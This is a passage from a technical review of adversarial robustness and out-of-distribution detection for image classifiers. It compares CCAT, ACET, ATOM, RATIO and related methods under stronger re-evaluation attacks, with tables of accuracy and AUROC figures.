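The middle 40% of this path lies outside the training balls, and the network still gave uniform predictions there. Two different digits almost always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, so a blend with a share $\kappa$ of the 7 differs from the 2 by about $\kappa$ in that pixel. Blends with $\kappa$ below 0.3 lie in the ball around the 2, and those above 0.7 lie in the ball around the 7. The plot shows the uniform predictions for only a few pairs of test digits, and MNIST is also the dataset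 on which CCAT performed best at a larger radius.

### How the result depended on the search

Stutz and colleagues tested CCAT on SVHN with seven kinds of attack, using 84 restarts in total, and kept the worst input for each image. The best single run had a success rate of 23.6% against CCAT, and all the runs together reached 39.1%. Against ordinary adversarial training, the best single run reached 52.1% and all the runs together 56.0%. One good run is therefore nearly enough to measure the robustness of adversarial training, but CCAT's measured robustness depended on how many different searches they ran.

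The measured error also depended on the details of each search. On SVHN, PGD found errors on 4.0% of the images with 40 steps, 5.0% with 200 and 22.8% with 1,000. Doubling the steps again added half a point. These runs started at the clean image, while a run of 2,000 steps from a random point in the ball found errors on only 5.2%. Backtracking takes a step only if it raises the confidence and otherwise shrinks the step size. Without it, the search found 2.6%. The 40-step attack that CCAT trains against finds about a tenth of the errors that the full set of attacks found.

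The target probabilities probably explain this. A classifier that is 99% confident on a clean CIFAR-10 image, with the rest spread equally over nine classes, has a gap of 6.8 between the leading logit and the others. At a change of 20% of $\epsilon$, which is 0.006 per pixel value, the target confidence of 0.20 corresponds to a gap of 0.8. The gap must fall by 6 over this tiny distance and then stay nearly constant across the rest of the ball. A search from a random point usually begins on this plateau, where the gradient barely indicates where the confident inputs are, while a search from the clean image starts on the slope. Isolated peaks of wrong confidence could remain on the plateau, and gradient-based attacks would rarely find them.

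Stutz and colleagues interpret the gap between 23.6% and 39.1% as a sign that CCAT is harder to attack, which has some practical value. But a classifier can be hard to attack because it has few weak points or because they are hard to find, and only testing with stronger attacks can distinguish the two.

### A stronger attack on retrained classifiers

*Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023), one of the later studies that use CCAT for comparison, describes CCAT as reliably rejecting perturbed inputs, including those with large changes. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) tested that claim in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* and got a much less favourable result.

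Two attacks were compared on the same CCAT classifiers, trained with the original recipe. Both search for confident mistakes. The first, the PGD attack with backtracking that Stutz and colleagues had developed, used 1,000 steps and ten restarts. The second used 200 steps with momentum and no backtracking, started from the clean image and from random points, and repeated the search with several step sizes.

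Chen and colleagues report robust accuracy with detection, which counts a test image as correct if the classifier accepts and correctly labels the clean version, and either rejects or correctly labels each attacked version. Their thresholds reject 1% of correctly classified clean images on MNIST and 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Stutz and colleagues kept 99% of these images on every dataset and used a different denominator, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

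| Dataset and radius | Backtracking attack | Attack with several step sizes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (trained) | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, 8/255 (trained) | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (trained) | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% |

The new attack removed almost all of the robustness at twice the training radius on SVHN and CIFAR-10. When the radius doubled, the SVHN classifier lost 36 points under the new attack, compared with only 2 under the older one. So on these two datasets, the apparent robustness at the larger radius was mostly due to the older attack's weak search. On MNIST, robustness still extrapolated to the larger radius under the new attack.

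Rejection by confidence can also be added to ordinary adversarial training. Chen and colleagues found that this combination reached 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the trained radius, compared with 27.7% for CCAT. On SVHN, the two methods were close, at 46.1% and 45.3%. At the larger radius, both were below 12% on both datasets. On MNIST at radius 0.4, adversarial training with rejection fell to zero, while CCAT kept 75.5%.

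Chen and colleagues have an interest in the outcome because they compare CCAT with their own method, but this doesn't affect the attack results, since every success is a concrete input that the classifier accepts and mislabels. Their tests only cover attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value, not the $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ attacks or the repainted borders. CCAT's greatest advantages over adversarial training are among the cases they left out, and the evidence for those advantages comes from the same backtracking attack that proved too weak on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

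### Rejecting images that have hardly changed

Chen and colleagues also object to how studies of rejection measure success. If rejecting an altered image is never penalized, a classifier can score well by rejecting images that look unaltered to people. Their example is a self-driving car that rejects a slightly changed speed limit sign and may need a person to step in. An attacker who can cause rejections at will can disable such a system without making it misread a sign.

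CCAT is particularly vulnerable to small changes that make it reject an image. On MNIST, the CCAT classifier rejected only 1.82% of the clean test images, but attackers could make it reject 99.30% of the test images by changing each pixel value by at most 0.02, about 5 of 255 grey steps. They searched for the lowest confidence within that limit instead of the highest.

This result is expected from the training target. In the MNIST experiments of Stutz and colleagues, the confidence threshold for accepting an image was 0.85. The target for the correct class falls below 0.85 once the change exceeds 0.0054, less than two grey steps, and at 0.02 it is 0.55. A network that learned its targets perfectly would reject nearly every image that the training attack had altered even slightly. A smaller exponent would make the confidence fall more slowly, but the classifier would also accept more of the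 attacked images that it misclassifies.

Chen and colleagues define a total robust loss that penalizes both confident mistakes and rejections of slightly perturbed images. In one version, the loss is 1 for accepting a misclassified image or rejecting one perturbed by at most 5% of the attack radius, and 0 otherwise. CCAT had a loss of 1.000 on both SVHN and CIFAR-10, so the attacks succeeded on every test image. Adversarial training with rejection had losses of 0.539 and 0.501, barely higher than when rejecting perturbed images is not penalized.

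On these two datasets, 5% of the radius is 0.4 of a grey step. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small, so this extreme result applies to attackers who can set the network's input values directly. On MNIST, the changes are 5 grey steps, which an ordinary file can store.

Their own method starts from an adversarially trained network and rejects an input if a short PGD search around it changes the predicted class. It therefore rejects inputs close to a boundary between classes, regardless of the network's confidence. Its best version had a robust accuracy of 57.1% on CIFAR-10 at the radius used in training but only 21.9% at twice that radius, so large changes to photographs remain an unsolved problem for this method as well.

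### RATIO keeps the label around training images

RATIO, the method of Augustin and colleagues, also combines adversarial training with low confidence, but it assigns the two to different places. Around a labelled image it demands the correct label, and around an outlier it demands a uniform prediction. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\|u-x\|_2\le\epsilon_i} -\log p_y(u)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_2\le\epsilon_o} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\log p_k(u)\Big]$$

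The first term is ordinary adversarial training and the second is ACET with the OE penalty. RATIO trains the classifier to still classify a slightly altered 7 as a 7, whereas CCAT trains it toward a uniform prediction and then rejects the image. However, RATIO needs a collection of outliers. For SVHN and the CIFAR datasets, Augustin and colleagues used Tiny Images as the outliers, with $\epsilon_o = 1$, and tried 0.25 and 0.5 for $\epsilon_i$.

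They tested the classifiers with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients. The table gives results for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under any $\ell_2$ change of up to 0.5, without a reject option. The adversarial AUROC is an average over several sets of outliers that an attacker may change by up to 1. The mean maximal confidence is measured on unaltered outliers.

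| Training | Robust accuracy | Adversarial AUROC | Mean maximal confidence on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.016 | 0.620 |
| OE | 0.0% | 0.087 | 0.319 |
| ACET | 52.3% | 0.819 | 0.391 |
| Adversarial training, radius 0.5 | 70.4% | 0.574 | 0.558 |
| RATIO, $\epsilon_i = 0.5$ | 73.3% | 0.836 | 0.319 |
| RATIO, $\epsilon_i = 0.25$ | 70.5% | 0.843 | 0.339 |

Adversarial training left the classifier overconfident on outliers, and OE did not protect it against any attack. RATIO, which combines the two, did at least as well as each method on the task that method was designed for. Results were similar on SVHN, where the adversarial AUROC was 0.975 for RATIO and 0.511 for adversarial training. CIFAR-100 was harder, with 0.555 for RATIO and 0.299 for adversarial training.

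The second term also improved robustness on the labelled images, although it doesn't use them. Augustin and colleagues suggest that training on attacked outliers teaches the classifier to ignore small, meaningless patterns, including in labelled images. ACET's result supports this, since it reached 52.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without training on attacked labelled images. They also note that adversarial training tends to overfit its training set, while RATIO was most robust at the end of training, which they attribute to the additional images.

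RATIO was easier to train than ACET. With a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, the attack seemed to stop working partway through ACET training, and the resulting classifier did not resist attacks on outliers. Augustin and colleagues had to use an 18-layer network instead, so the ACET row comes from a smaller network than the other rows. On CIFAR-100, ACET failed even with the smaller network. They did not have this problem with RATIO and think the attacks on labelled images stabilize its training.

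When an attacker alters an outlier to raise a RATIO classifier's confidence in a class, the image tends to show recognizable features of that class before the confidence becomes high. With an ordinary classifier, the attacker can reach high confidence by adding only fine noise. Attacks on adversarially trained classifiers also produce class features when they start from labelled images, but when they start from outliers they often reach high confidence without them.

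## Stronger attacks on the trained classifiers

The attacks on CCAT showed that the choice of search method can matter a lot. Classifiers trained with ACET and similar methods are also hard to test, because the training flattens the network's output around outliers and PGD needs a gradient to follow.

### Zero gradients around outliers

Within one polytope the logits are $f(x) = Vx + a$. If $v_j$ is row $j$ of $V$, the gradient of the log-probability of class $k$ is

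$$\nabla \log p_k(x) = v_k - \sum_j p_j(x)\, v_j$$

The gradient is exactly zero if all the rows are equal. This happens, for example, when every unit in the last hidden layer is off, because the logits are then constant. With a zero gradient, PGD returns the input it started from.

The ideal ACET classifier gives a uniform prediction throughout the ball, so its gradient there is zero as well. A zero gradient at an outlier therefore doesn't show whether a classifier is safe in the whole ball or is flat at the centre and confident near the edge. Bitterwolf et al. (2020) note that attacks on real images rarely have this problem, since an accurate classifier is unlikely to be flat throughout the ball around a real image.

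Suppose a two-class classifier takes a single pixel $x$ as input. The gap between its logits is 0 for $x$ above 0.5 and $40\,(0.5 - x)$ below that. An outlier at 0.7 with $\epsilon = 0.3$ has a ball from 0.4 to 1.0. PGD starts at 0.7, where the gradient is zero, so it stays there and returns a confidence of 0.5. But at 0.4 the gap is 4 and the confidence is 0.98. A random start lands on the slope with probability 1/6, so five random starts all miss it about 40% of the time.

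Random starts help much less with real images. Suppose a unit switches on only when the average of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image falls by 0.2. An attacker with $\epsilon = 0.3$ can turn the unit on by darkening every pixel, but a random starting point in the ball typically shifts the average by only about 0.003.

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran into this problem on MNIST, where random starts often put the search for confident inputs in a completely flat region. They made three changes to the attack.

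- They started within 0.01 of the original image instead of anywhere in the ball of radius 0.3.
- They also started from a version with higher contrast, in which values above 0.7 become 1 and all others fall by 0.3, but not below 0.
- They took the most confident points found on the other classifiers and used them as starting points.

CEDA looked much more robust without the borrowed starting points. Bitterwolf and colleagues were surprised that these affected CEDA and OE so differently. One possible reason, which they don't test, is that the CEDA penalty still pushes strongly on almost uniform predictions, while the push of the OE penalty fades to zero as predictions approach uniform. CEDA may therefore make the classifier flatter around an outlier, which would hide more of the gradients.

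### The gains claimed for ATOM

ATOM, a method by Chen and colleagues, seemed to be a large improvement on ACET. It adds a class for outliers and trains on attacked outliers that are hard to recognize. Chen and colleagues trained densely connected networks on CIFAR with Tiny Images as outliers and averaged the results over six sets of real images. The table gives the percentage of outliers that each classifier accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR images.

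| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-10, ACET | CIFAR-10, ATOM | CIFAR-100, OE | CIFAR-100, ACET | CIFAR-100, ATOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.7 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 49.2 | 50.9 | 32.3 |
| Corrupted | 56.3 | 66.9 | 25.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 93.2 |
| Attacked in an epsilon-ball | 99.9 | 74.5 | 20.6 | 100.0 | 76.3 | 38.7 |
| Corrupted and attacked | 100.0 | 96.9 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 93.4 |

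For the corrupted outliers, Chen and colleagues made 75 versions of each image, with effects such as blur and noise at five strengths, and kept the one the detector rated most like normal data. ATOM had not been trained on such images. On attacked outliers, its average AUROC was 0.889 for CIFAR-10 and 0.880 for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.781 and 0.595 for ACET.

They also removed the selection of hard outliers, which raised the share of attacked outliers accepted by about 24 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 32 on CIFAR-100. Training without the attack raised it by 79 points on CIFAR-10, so the classifier accepted almost every attacked outlier.

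### The re-evaluation by Meinke and colleagues

Meinke and colleagues tested ACET and ATOM with a broader set of attacks. Each attack directly raised the score that the detector uses, and the researchers kept the highest score found for each image.

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes, ran for 500 steps with five restarts.
- A 200-step PGD with momentum started with a step size of 0.1. It halved the step size whenever a step failed to raise the confidence and otherwise increased it by 10%.
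- Square Attack, which needs only the classifier's outputs and no gradients, used 5,000 queries per image.

The 200-step PGD started from seven points: a copy of the image with contrast reduced as far as the ball allowed, three random points in the ball, and three copies of the image with very faint Gaussian noise. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that raise the score, so it can leave a flat region that would stop PGD.

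The attacks altered only the outliers, within a radius of only 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels. Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET and ATOM at this radius with the original code, using 18-layer residual networks. They took the outliers from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, because of the objections to Tiny Images. They also tested the classifiers that Chen and colleagues had published, which were trained on Tiny Images at the larger radius of 8/255 (0.031).

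The table gives the adversarial AUROC within the radius of 0.01.

| Trained on | Test outliers | OE, retrained | ACET, retrained | ATOM, retrained | ACET, published | ATOM, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | below 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.217 | 0.805 | 0.144 |
| | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.000 | 0.046 | 0.241 | 0.876 | 0.086 |
| | Classrooms | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.201 | 0.950 | 0.400 |
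| | Smooth noise | 0.015 | 0.402 | 0.732 | 0.983 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.503 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.670 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| | Classrooms | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.756 | 0.021 | 0.093 |
| | Smooth noise | 0.005 | 0.128 | 0.807 | 0.003 | 0.150 |

OE had no resistance to the attacks, as expected, since it never trains on attacked outliers. The results for the published ATOM classifiers undermine the original claims the most. Chen and colleagues had trained these classifiers for a radius three times as large, but the new attacks still brought the AUROC below 0.5 on every test set. The earlier attack had failed to find the inputs on which the classifiers were confident.

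Chen and colleagues had reported that ATOM resisted attacks much better than ACET. The stronger attacks also reversed this ranking for the published CIFAR-10 classifiers, with ACET reaching an AUROC of 0.876 on house numbers and ATOM only 0.086. Meinke and colleagues write that the published classifiers do even worse than the retrained ones. That is true for CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 the published ACET classifier did far better than the retrained one, and the published ATOM classifier did better on classrooms.

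The retrained ATOM classifier for CIFAR-100 was an exception, keeping an AUROC between 0.503 and 0.807, but with a large loss of accuracy. It would still be of little use with an ordinary threshold. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-100 images, it also accepted 86.0% of the attacked smooth noise, 94.7% of the attacked classroom images and over 97% of the other two sets.

Meinke and colleagues also raised the radius to 8/255 for the classifiers trained at 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was then at most 0.038 for ACET and 0.096 for ATOM, both on smooth noise.

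### Robustness on some test sets and not on others

The retrained classifiers' adversarial AUROC varied widely between test sets. For CIFAR-10, ATOM reached 1.000 on uniform noise, 0.747 on textures and 0.220 on scenes from Places365. It reached 0.984 on LSUN scenes shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels but only 0.121 on crops from the same collection. ACET reached 0.913 and 0.025 on these two sets. Both sets show scenes, so the classifiers probably respond to traces of the shrinking. This fits the objection of Peng and colleagues that outlier training can teach a network to recognize how a dataset was processed.

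ACET and ATOM did badly even on new OpenImages photographs, the kind of outlier they had trained on. Before any attack, their AUROC on these was 0.817 and 0.734, compared with 0.840 for an ordinary classifier and 0.997 for OE. Neither had learned its task, so the results for the retrained CIFAR-10 classifiers probably reflect failed training more than strong attacks.

Meinke and colleagues report that training with either method gives inconsistent results and sometimes produces almost no robustness, but they don't say how often. Augustin and colleagues had also seen the attack stop working partway through ACET training with a 50-layer network, so the problem isn't limited to one group's code.

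### Why the reports on ACET differ

Hein and colleagues had found an AUROC of 0.999 for ACET on adversarial noise with CIFAR-10, using a radius of 0.3. The re-evaluation used a radius of 0.01 and found much lower scores. The smaller radius can't explain the difference, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one, and a classifier with low confidence throughout the larger ball also has low confidence in the smaller one.

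The choice of outliers explains at least part of the difference. Hein and colleagues trained on noise and attacked new noise of the same kind, whereas the re-evaluation mostly attacked photographs. The retrained classifiers also did better on attacked smooth noise than on house numbers or classrooms.

The attack may explain some of the rest. Hein and colleagues used only one kind of PGD, and on CIFAR-100 it raised the confidence on a noise image either to 100% or not at all. This would happen if PGD got stuck where the confidence is flat, but also if the classifier's confidence stayed low around most noise images. Both re-evaluations trained ACET on photographs, so they don't show whether the noise-trained classifiers would resist the newer attacks.

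Bitterwolf and colleagues (2020) report a much better result for ACET trained on photographs. They found that Tiny Images worked much better than smooth noise as training outliers, and that the OE penalty worked better than the original CEDA penalty. They attacked the classifiers using Auto-PGD with 500 steps and five restarts, along with starting points taken from other classifiers. The table compares their CIFAR-10 ACET classifier with the published and retrained ones from the re-evaluation, all attacked within a radius of 0.01.

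| Network | Training outliers | Training radius | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Classrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network (2020 paper) | Tiny Images | 0.01 | 0.745 | 0.880 | 0.912 |
| Densely connected network (published) | Tiny Images | 0.031 | 0.805 | 0.876 | 0.950 |
| 18-layer residual network (retrained) | OpenImages | 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.037 |

The attack can't explain the gap between the last two rows, because Meinke and colleagues used the same attacks on both classifiers. Both successful classifiers were trained with outliers from Tiny Images, which suggests that the choice of outliers matters. But so was the published ACET classifier for CIFAR-100, and its AUROC under attack was close to zero. The classifiers also differ in network, training radius and random variation between runs, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it remains unclear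 when ACET works. Two groups got good results on CIFAR-10 that held up under varied attacks, so ACET can work, but a user can't rely on it without testing the trained classifier.

In the 2020 paper, ACET also did well on the easier SVHN task. With a radius of 0.03, its AUROC was at least 0.994 on attacked CIFAR images and classrooms. For MNIST, with a radius of 0.3, it was 0.984 on clothing but only 0.615 on handwritten letters.

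Interval bounds certify a limit on the confidence that no attack can exceed, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which attack is used. For their own two-network classifier, Meinke and colleagues certify an AUROC of at least 0.533 on attacked house numbers. Their attacks lowered it to 0.541, so a stronger attack could lower it by at most another 0.008.

### Training outliers that lie too far away

Later work on robust detection has focused on the choice of outliers. The detectors ALOE and ATD combine adversarial training with outliers from Tiny ImageNet. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) replaced these outliers with house numbers, handwritten digits or Gaussian noise and left everything else unchanged. Both detectors became notably worse at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack.

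They illustrate the cause with normally distributed data. Normal inputs lie around the origin with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the test outliers lie around a point at distance 4. The training outliers lie in the same direction at distance $d$. The best classifier puts its boundary halfway between the normal inputs and the training outliers, at $d/2$. If an attacker can move each test outlier by 0.5 toward the normal inputs, the share of test outliers that cross the boundary is as follows.

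| Distance of the training outliers | Boundary | Attacked test outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7% |
| 6 | 3 | 31% |
| 8 | 4 | 69% |

Training outliers that are too far away thus leave the boundary too far from the normal data. If the training outliers lie in only one direction, the classifier accepts test outliers on the opposite side. Mirzaei and colleagues prove that outliers spread over a whole sphere around the normal data avoid this when the clusters are very tight. The example concerns a classifier that separates normal data from outliers, not a ReLU network with a uniform target. It still fits the finding that noise training left Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier as confident as before on photographs of other objects.

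RODEO creates outliers near the normal data. It finds words close in meaning to the class names, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds phrases such as "broken screw". An image generator then alters training images until they match these words, and a filter removes any that still look normal. The detector trains on attacked versions of both the generated and the normal images and scores an input by the probability of the outlier class. Like ATOM, it adds an outlier class instead of penalizing confidence.

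### Detectors tested at 8/255

In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) compared several of these detectors with their own, AROS. Their attacks could lower the scores of normal CIFAR images as well as raise those of outliers. They used PGD with 1,000 steps and ten random starts, AutoAttack, and an adaptive version of AutoAttack, all with a radius of 8/255. The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

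| Detector | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, adaptive AutoAttack | House numbers, PGD | LSUN scenes, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 0.942 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.010 |
| ALOE | 0.788 | 0.161 | 0.115 | 0.266 | 0.507 |
| ATD | 0.820 | 0.371 | 0.348 | 0.390 | 0.681 |
| RODEO | 0.756 | 0.378 | 0.323 | 0.382 | 0.851 |
| AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.764 | 0.864 | 0.824 |

ATOM again collapsed, but this test is harsher than the one it was designed for, because it never trained on attacked normal images. ALOE, which combines adversarial training with Outlier Exposure, is the closest of the five to low-confidence training. On CIFAR-100 its AUROC was 0.161, about the same as the 0.160 of a classifier adversarially trained without outliers and scored by softmax confidence. On house numbers the outliers helped a little (0.266 against 0.197).

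The original studies of these detectors used easier tests. The ALOE paper used a radius of 1/255. The ATD and RODEO papers tested CIFAR-10 against a combination of several datasets instead of against CIFAR-100. The combination included handwritten digits, which look very different from CIFAR-10 images and raised the reported robustness. The weak figures for RODEO come from the AROS paper, which has the same first author, Mirzaei, as the RODEO paper.

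AROS was much more robust, but it doesn't train for low confidence on outlier images. It first trains a classifier adversarially on the normal images. It fits a Gaussian to the classifier's internal features for each class and samples unlikely points from it as artificial outliers. A neural ordinary differential equation, a layer that computes its output by following a differential equation over time, then processes the features. An additional stability loss encourages small disturbances to die out over that time, and a last layer estimates the probability that the input is an outlier. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced the stability loss with ordinary cross-entropy, the AUROC under PGD fell from 0.801 to 0.176. Most of the measured robustness therefore comes from the stability loss, not from adversarial training alone.

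A layer that makes disturbances die out may also leave very small gradients for an attack to follow, as the flat regions of ACET do, which is a reason for caution. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free search, which reduces but doesn't remove this risk. The published figures for ATOM also looked strong until another group attacked the classifiers.

More recent papers test with more attacks, but their averages can hide a failure. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for using only one type of PGD attack, but its own results are averages over five attacks and a test without any attack. A detector with an AUROC of 0 under one attack and 0.9 in the other five conditions would average 0.75, although an attacker would choose the attack that works. Meinke and colleagues use the worst result for each image, which is a stricter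 measure.

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) instead scores several noisy copies of each input. Its tests attack the detection score with PGD at a range of radii. Adding more noise to the copies raised accuracy under attack but lowered it on unaltered images. Using more than 25 copies brought little further gain.

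## Measured confidence far from the data

The attacks on ACET and ATOM changed each pixel value by at most 0.3, so they don't show how confident the classifiers are farther away. Hein and colleagues measured this for the ordinary and ACET classifiers from their noise experiments, using the rays from their theorem.

### Scaling noise until the classifier is certain

They drew an image of uniform noise, multiplied all its pixel values by a factor $\alpha \ge 1$, and searched for the smallest $\alpha$ at which the classifier was 99.9% confident. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the median $\alpha$. They also clipped the scaled images back into the valid range, so that every value above 1 became 1, and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence.

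The last column gives the share of uniform pixel values above $1/\alpha$, which clipping turns into 1. These shares do not come from the paper.

| Trained on | Training | Median $\alpha$ for 99.9% confidence | Above 95% confidence after clipping | Values that clip to 1 at the median $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 1.5 | 98.7% | 33% |
| | ACET | $3.0 \times 10^{15}$ | 0.0% | 100% |
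| SVHN | ordinary | 28.1 | 99.9% | 96% |
| | ACET | 49.8 | 50.2% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 8.1 | 99.9% | 88% |
| | ACET | 45.3 | 3.4% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 9.9 | 99.8% | 90% |
| | ACET | 9.9 | 0.0% | 90% |

Hein and colleagues report that scaling up an input could always make a classifier overconfident, even after ACET. The training usually pushed the confident region outward, by a factor of 5.6 on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on SVHN, but on CIFAR-100 the median scaling factor needed to reach high confidence did not change.

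These distances are large compared with the range of valid images. A colour image of uniform noise is about 32 from the black image in $\ell_2$ distance, and the all-white image is 55 away. At $\alpha = 8.1$, the input is 259 away, almost five times as far as the all-white image. The ordinary MNIST classifier needed much smaller distances. At $\alpha = 1.5$, its inputs are about 24 from black, closer than the all-white MNIST image at 28.

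The formula for confidence along a ray converts these factors into slopes. With ten classes and equal offsets, the leading logit outgrows the others by about 1.1 per unit of $\alpha$ for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and by 0.2 after ACET. For MNIST after ACET, the difference is $3 \times 10^{-15}$, so in practice the classifier stays uncertain along a typical one of these rays. Such a tiny slope is unlikely to come from weights of ordinary size that almost cancel, because rounding errors in the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use would be far larger. Perhaps almost all units are off in these directions and weight decay has shrunk the remaining weights nearly to zero, but Hein and colleagues don't examine this.

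All the rays start at the black image and run through noise with positive pixel values, so the inputs get brighter along each ray. The test doesn't cover directions in which some pixel values become negative. It also leaves out CEDA and gives no measure of spread for the medians.

### Clipping the scaled noise to valid pixel values

Scaling uniform noise by even $\alpha = 1.01$ usually gives an invalid image, because the brightest of 784 uniform pixel values is typically about 0.999. An ordinary image file can't store such an input, so the clipped version is the relevant test for an image classifier. Clipping also resembles overexposure, where a camera sensor saturates and records every bright point as white.

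Hein and colleagues don't show the clipped images, but their appearance follows from the procedure. If each image was clipped at the $\alpha$ found for it, about $1/\alpha$ of its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rest equal 1. At $\alpha = 8.1$, two thirds of the pixels of a colour image are pure white, and most of the others are tinted because only one of their three colour values is below 1. At $\alpha = 45.3$, about 68 of the 3,072 values are below 1, so the image is white with a few faint specks.

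The ordinary classifiers gave at least 98.7% of these images more than 95% confidence, so they are also overconfident on inputs that a camera could produce. ACET reduced the share to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN half of the images still received more than 95% confidence.

The SVHN result is striking because the same classifier averaged only 0.101 confidence on adversarial noise. The near-white images lie well outside the balls it trained on. Every training noise image has at least one value of 0 after the contrast stretch, and a near-white image has a 1 in that position with about 98% probability. When it does, the two images differ by 1 there, more than three times the ball's radius of 0.3.

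The comparison between ordinary training and ACET is uneven because each classifier was tested on different images, scaled by its own $\alpha$. On CIFAR-10 the ACET classifier's images were much whiter. The median $\alpha$ matches only on CIFAR-100, where the share fell from 99.8% to 0.0%. ACET therefore lowered confidence inside the valid range on that dataset without moving the point outside it where confidence reaches 99.9%.

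Confidence on outliers can be high even when 0.0% of them have confidence above 95%. After ACET, the CIFAR-100 classifier's average confidence on real test images was 0.728, so an outlier with a confidence of 0.90 would be well above that average but would not count toward the share above 95%.

The test also samples only a tiny part of the valid range. Two near-white images from the SVHN test are about 6 apart in $\ell_2$ distance, compared with about 23 for two images of uniform noise. For the ACET classifier on MNIST, at least half of the 10,000 trials end in the same all-white image, so the 0.0% depends largely on the classifier's output on that one image.

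### Searching a larger region around noise

Meinke and Hein searched for confident inputs in regions that stretch much farther than an epsilon-ball in some directions. They compared ten methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including their own, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), which combines a network with two density models.

The test region around each of 200 uniform-noise images was the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times the uniform confidence. This limit is 11% for ten classes and 1.1% for CIFAR-100. With ten classes, the estimated density of the labelled data must stay below about 1/89 of the outlier density throughout the ball. The attack on every method was PGD with 500 steps and 50 random restarts, restricted to the same ball and to valid pixel values.

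Each noise image in the test has its own radius. Distance is measured not in raw pixels but by dividing the change in each direction by how much the training images vary in that direction. Natural images vary a lot in smooth patterns such as overall brightness and very little in fine grain, so a ball under this measure extends up to 1,000 times farther along the smoothest patterns than along the finest ones. Meinke and Hein show the radii as histograms in these rescaled units. The images the attack found were sometimes far from the original noise, but none of the balls contained a training or test image.

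The table gives the percentage of noise images for which the attack found an input with higher confidence than the median real test image. ACET appears twice, once trained around photographs from Tiny Images and once around uniform noise with $\epsilon = 0.3$.

| Trained on | Ordinary | OE | GAN images | ACET, photographs | ACET, noise | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 100.0 | 43.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
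| Fashion-MNIST | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SVHN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 64.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 89.5 | 3.5 | 96.5 | 0.0 |

CCU withstood the attack on every dataset, as its certificate guarantees. ACET trained on photographs came close, with an AUROC against the attacked noise of at least 0.958 on every dataset. OE failed on every image, although its AUROC on uniform noise without the attack was between 0.976 and 1.000. So did four methods that don't train on outliers: ensembles of networks, evidential deep learning (which replaces the softmax), and two detectors that rescore an ordinary classifier. Dropout at test time, which averages several randomly thinned copies of the network, failed on 72.5% to 100% of the images.

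ACET classifiers trained on attacked uniform noise still failed on the three colour datasets, even though the test attacks also started from uniform noise. Meinke and Hein explain that the balls used in training and in the test have different shapes and overlap little. The classifiers therefore learned low confidence on images within 0.3 of a noise image in every pixel, but not on smooth changes larger than 0.3. Photographs differ from one another mainly in smooth patterns, which may be why training around them helped more, but Meinke and Hein did not test this.

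CCU's guarantee does not ensure perfect detection, because CCU also gives some real images very low confidence. On CIFAR-10, 5.3% of the test images received a confidence below 11%. If the attacked noise reached the certified limit in every ball, CCU's AUROC would be 0.947 on CIFAR-10, 0.987 on CIFAR-100 and 0.999 on SVHN.

### Classifiers at a distance of 10,000

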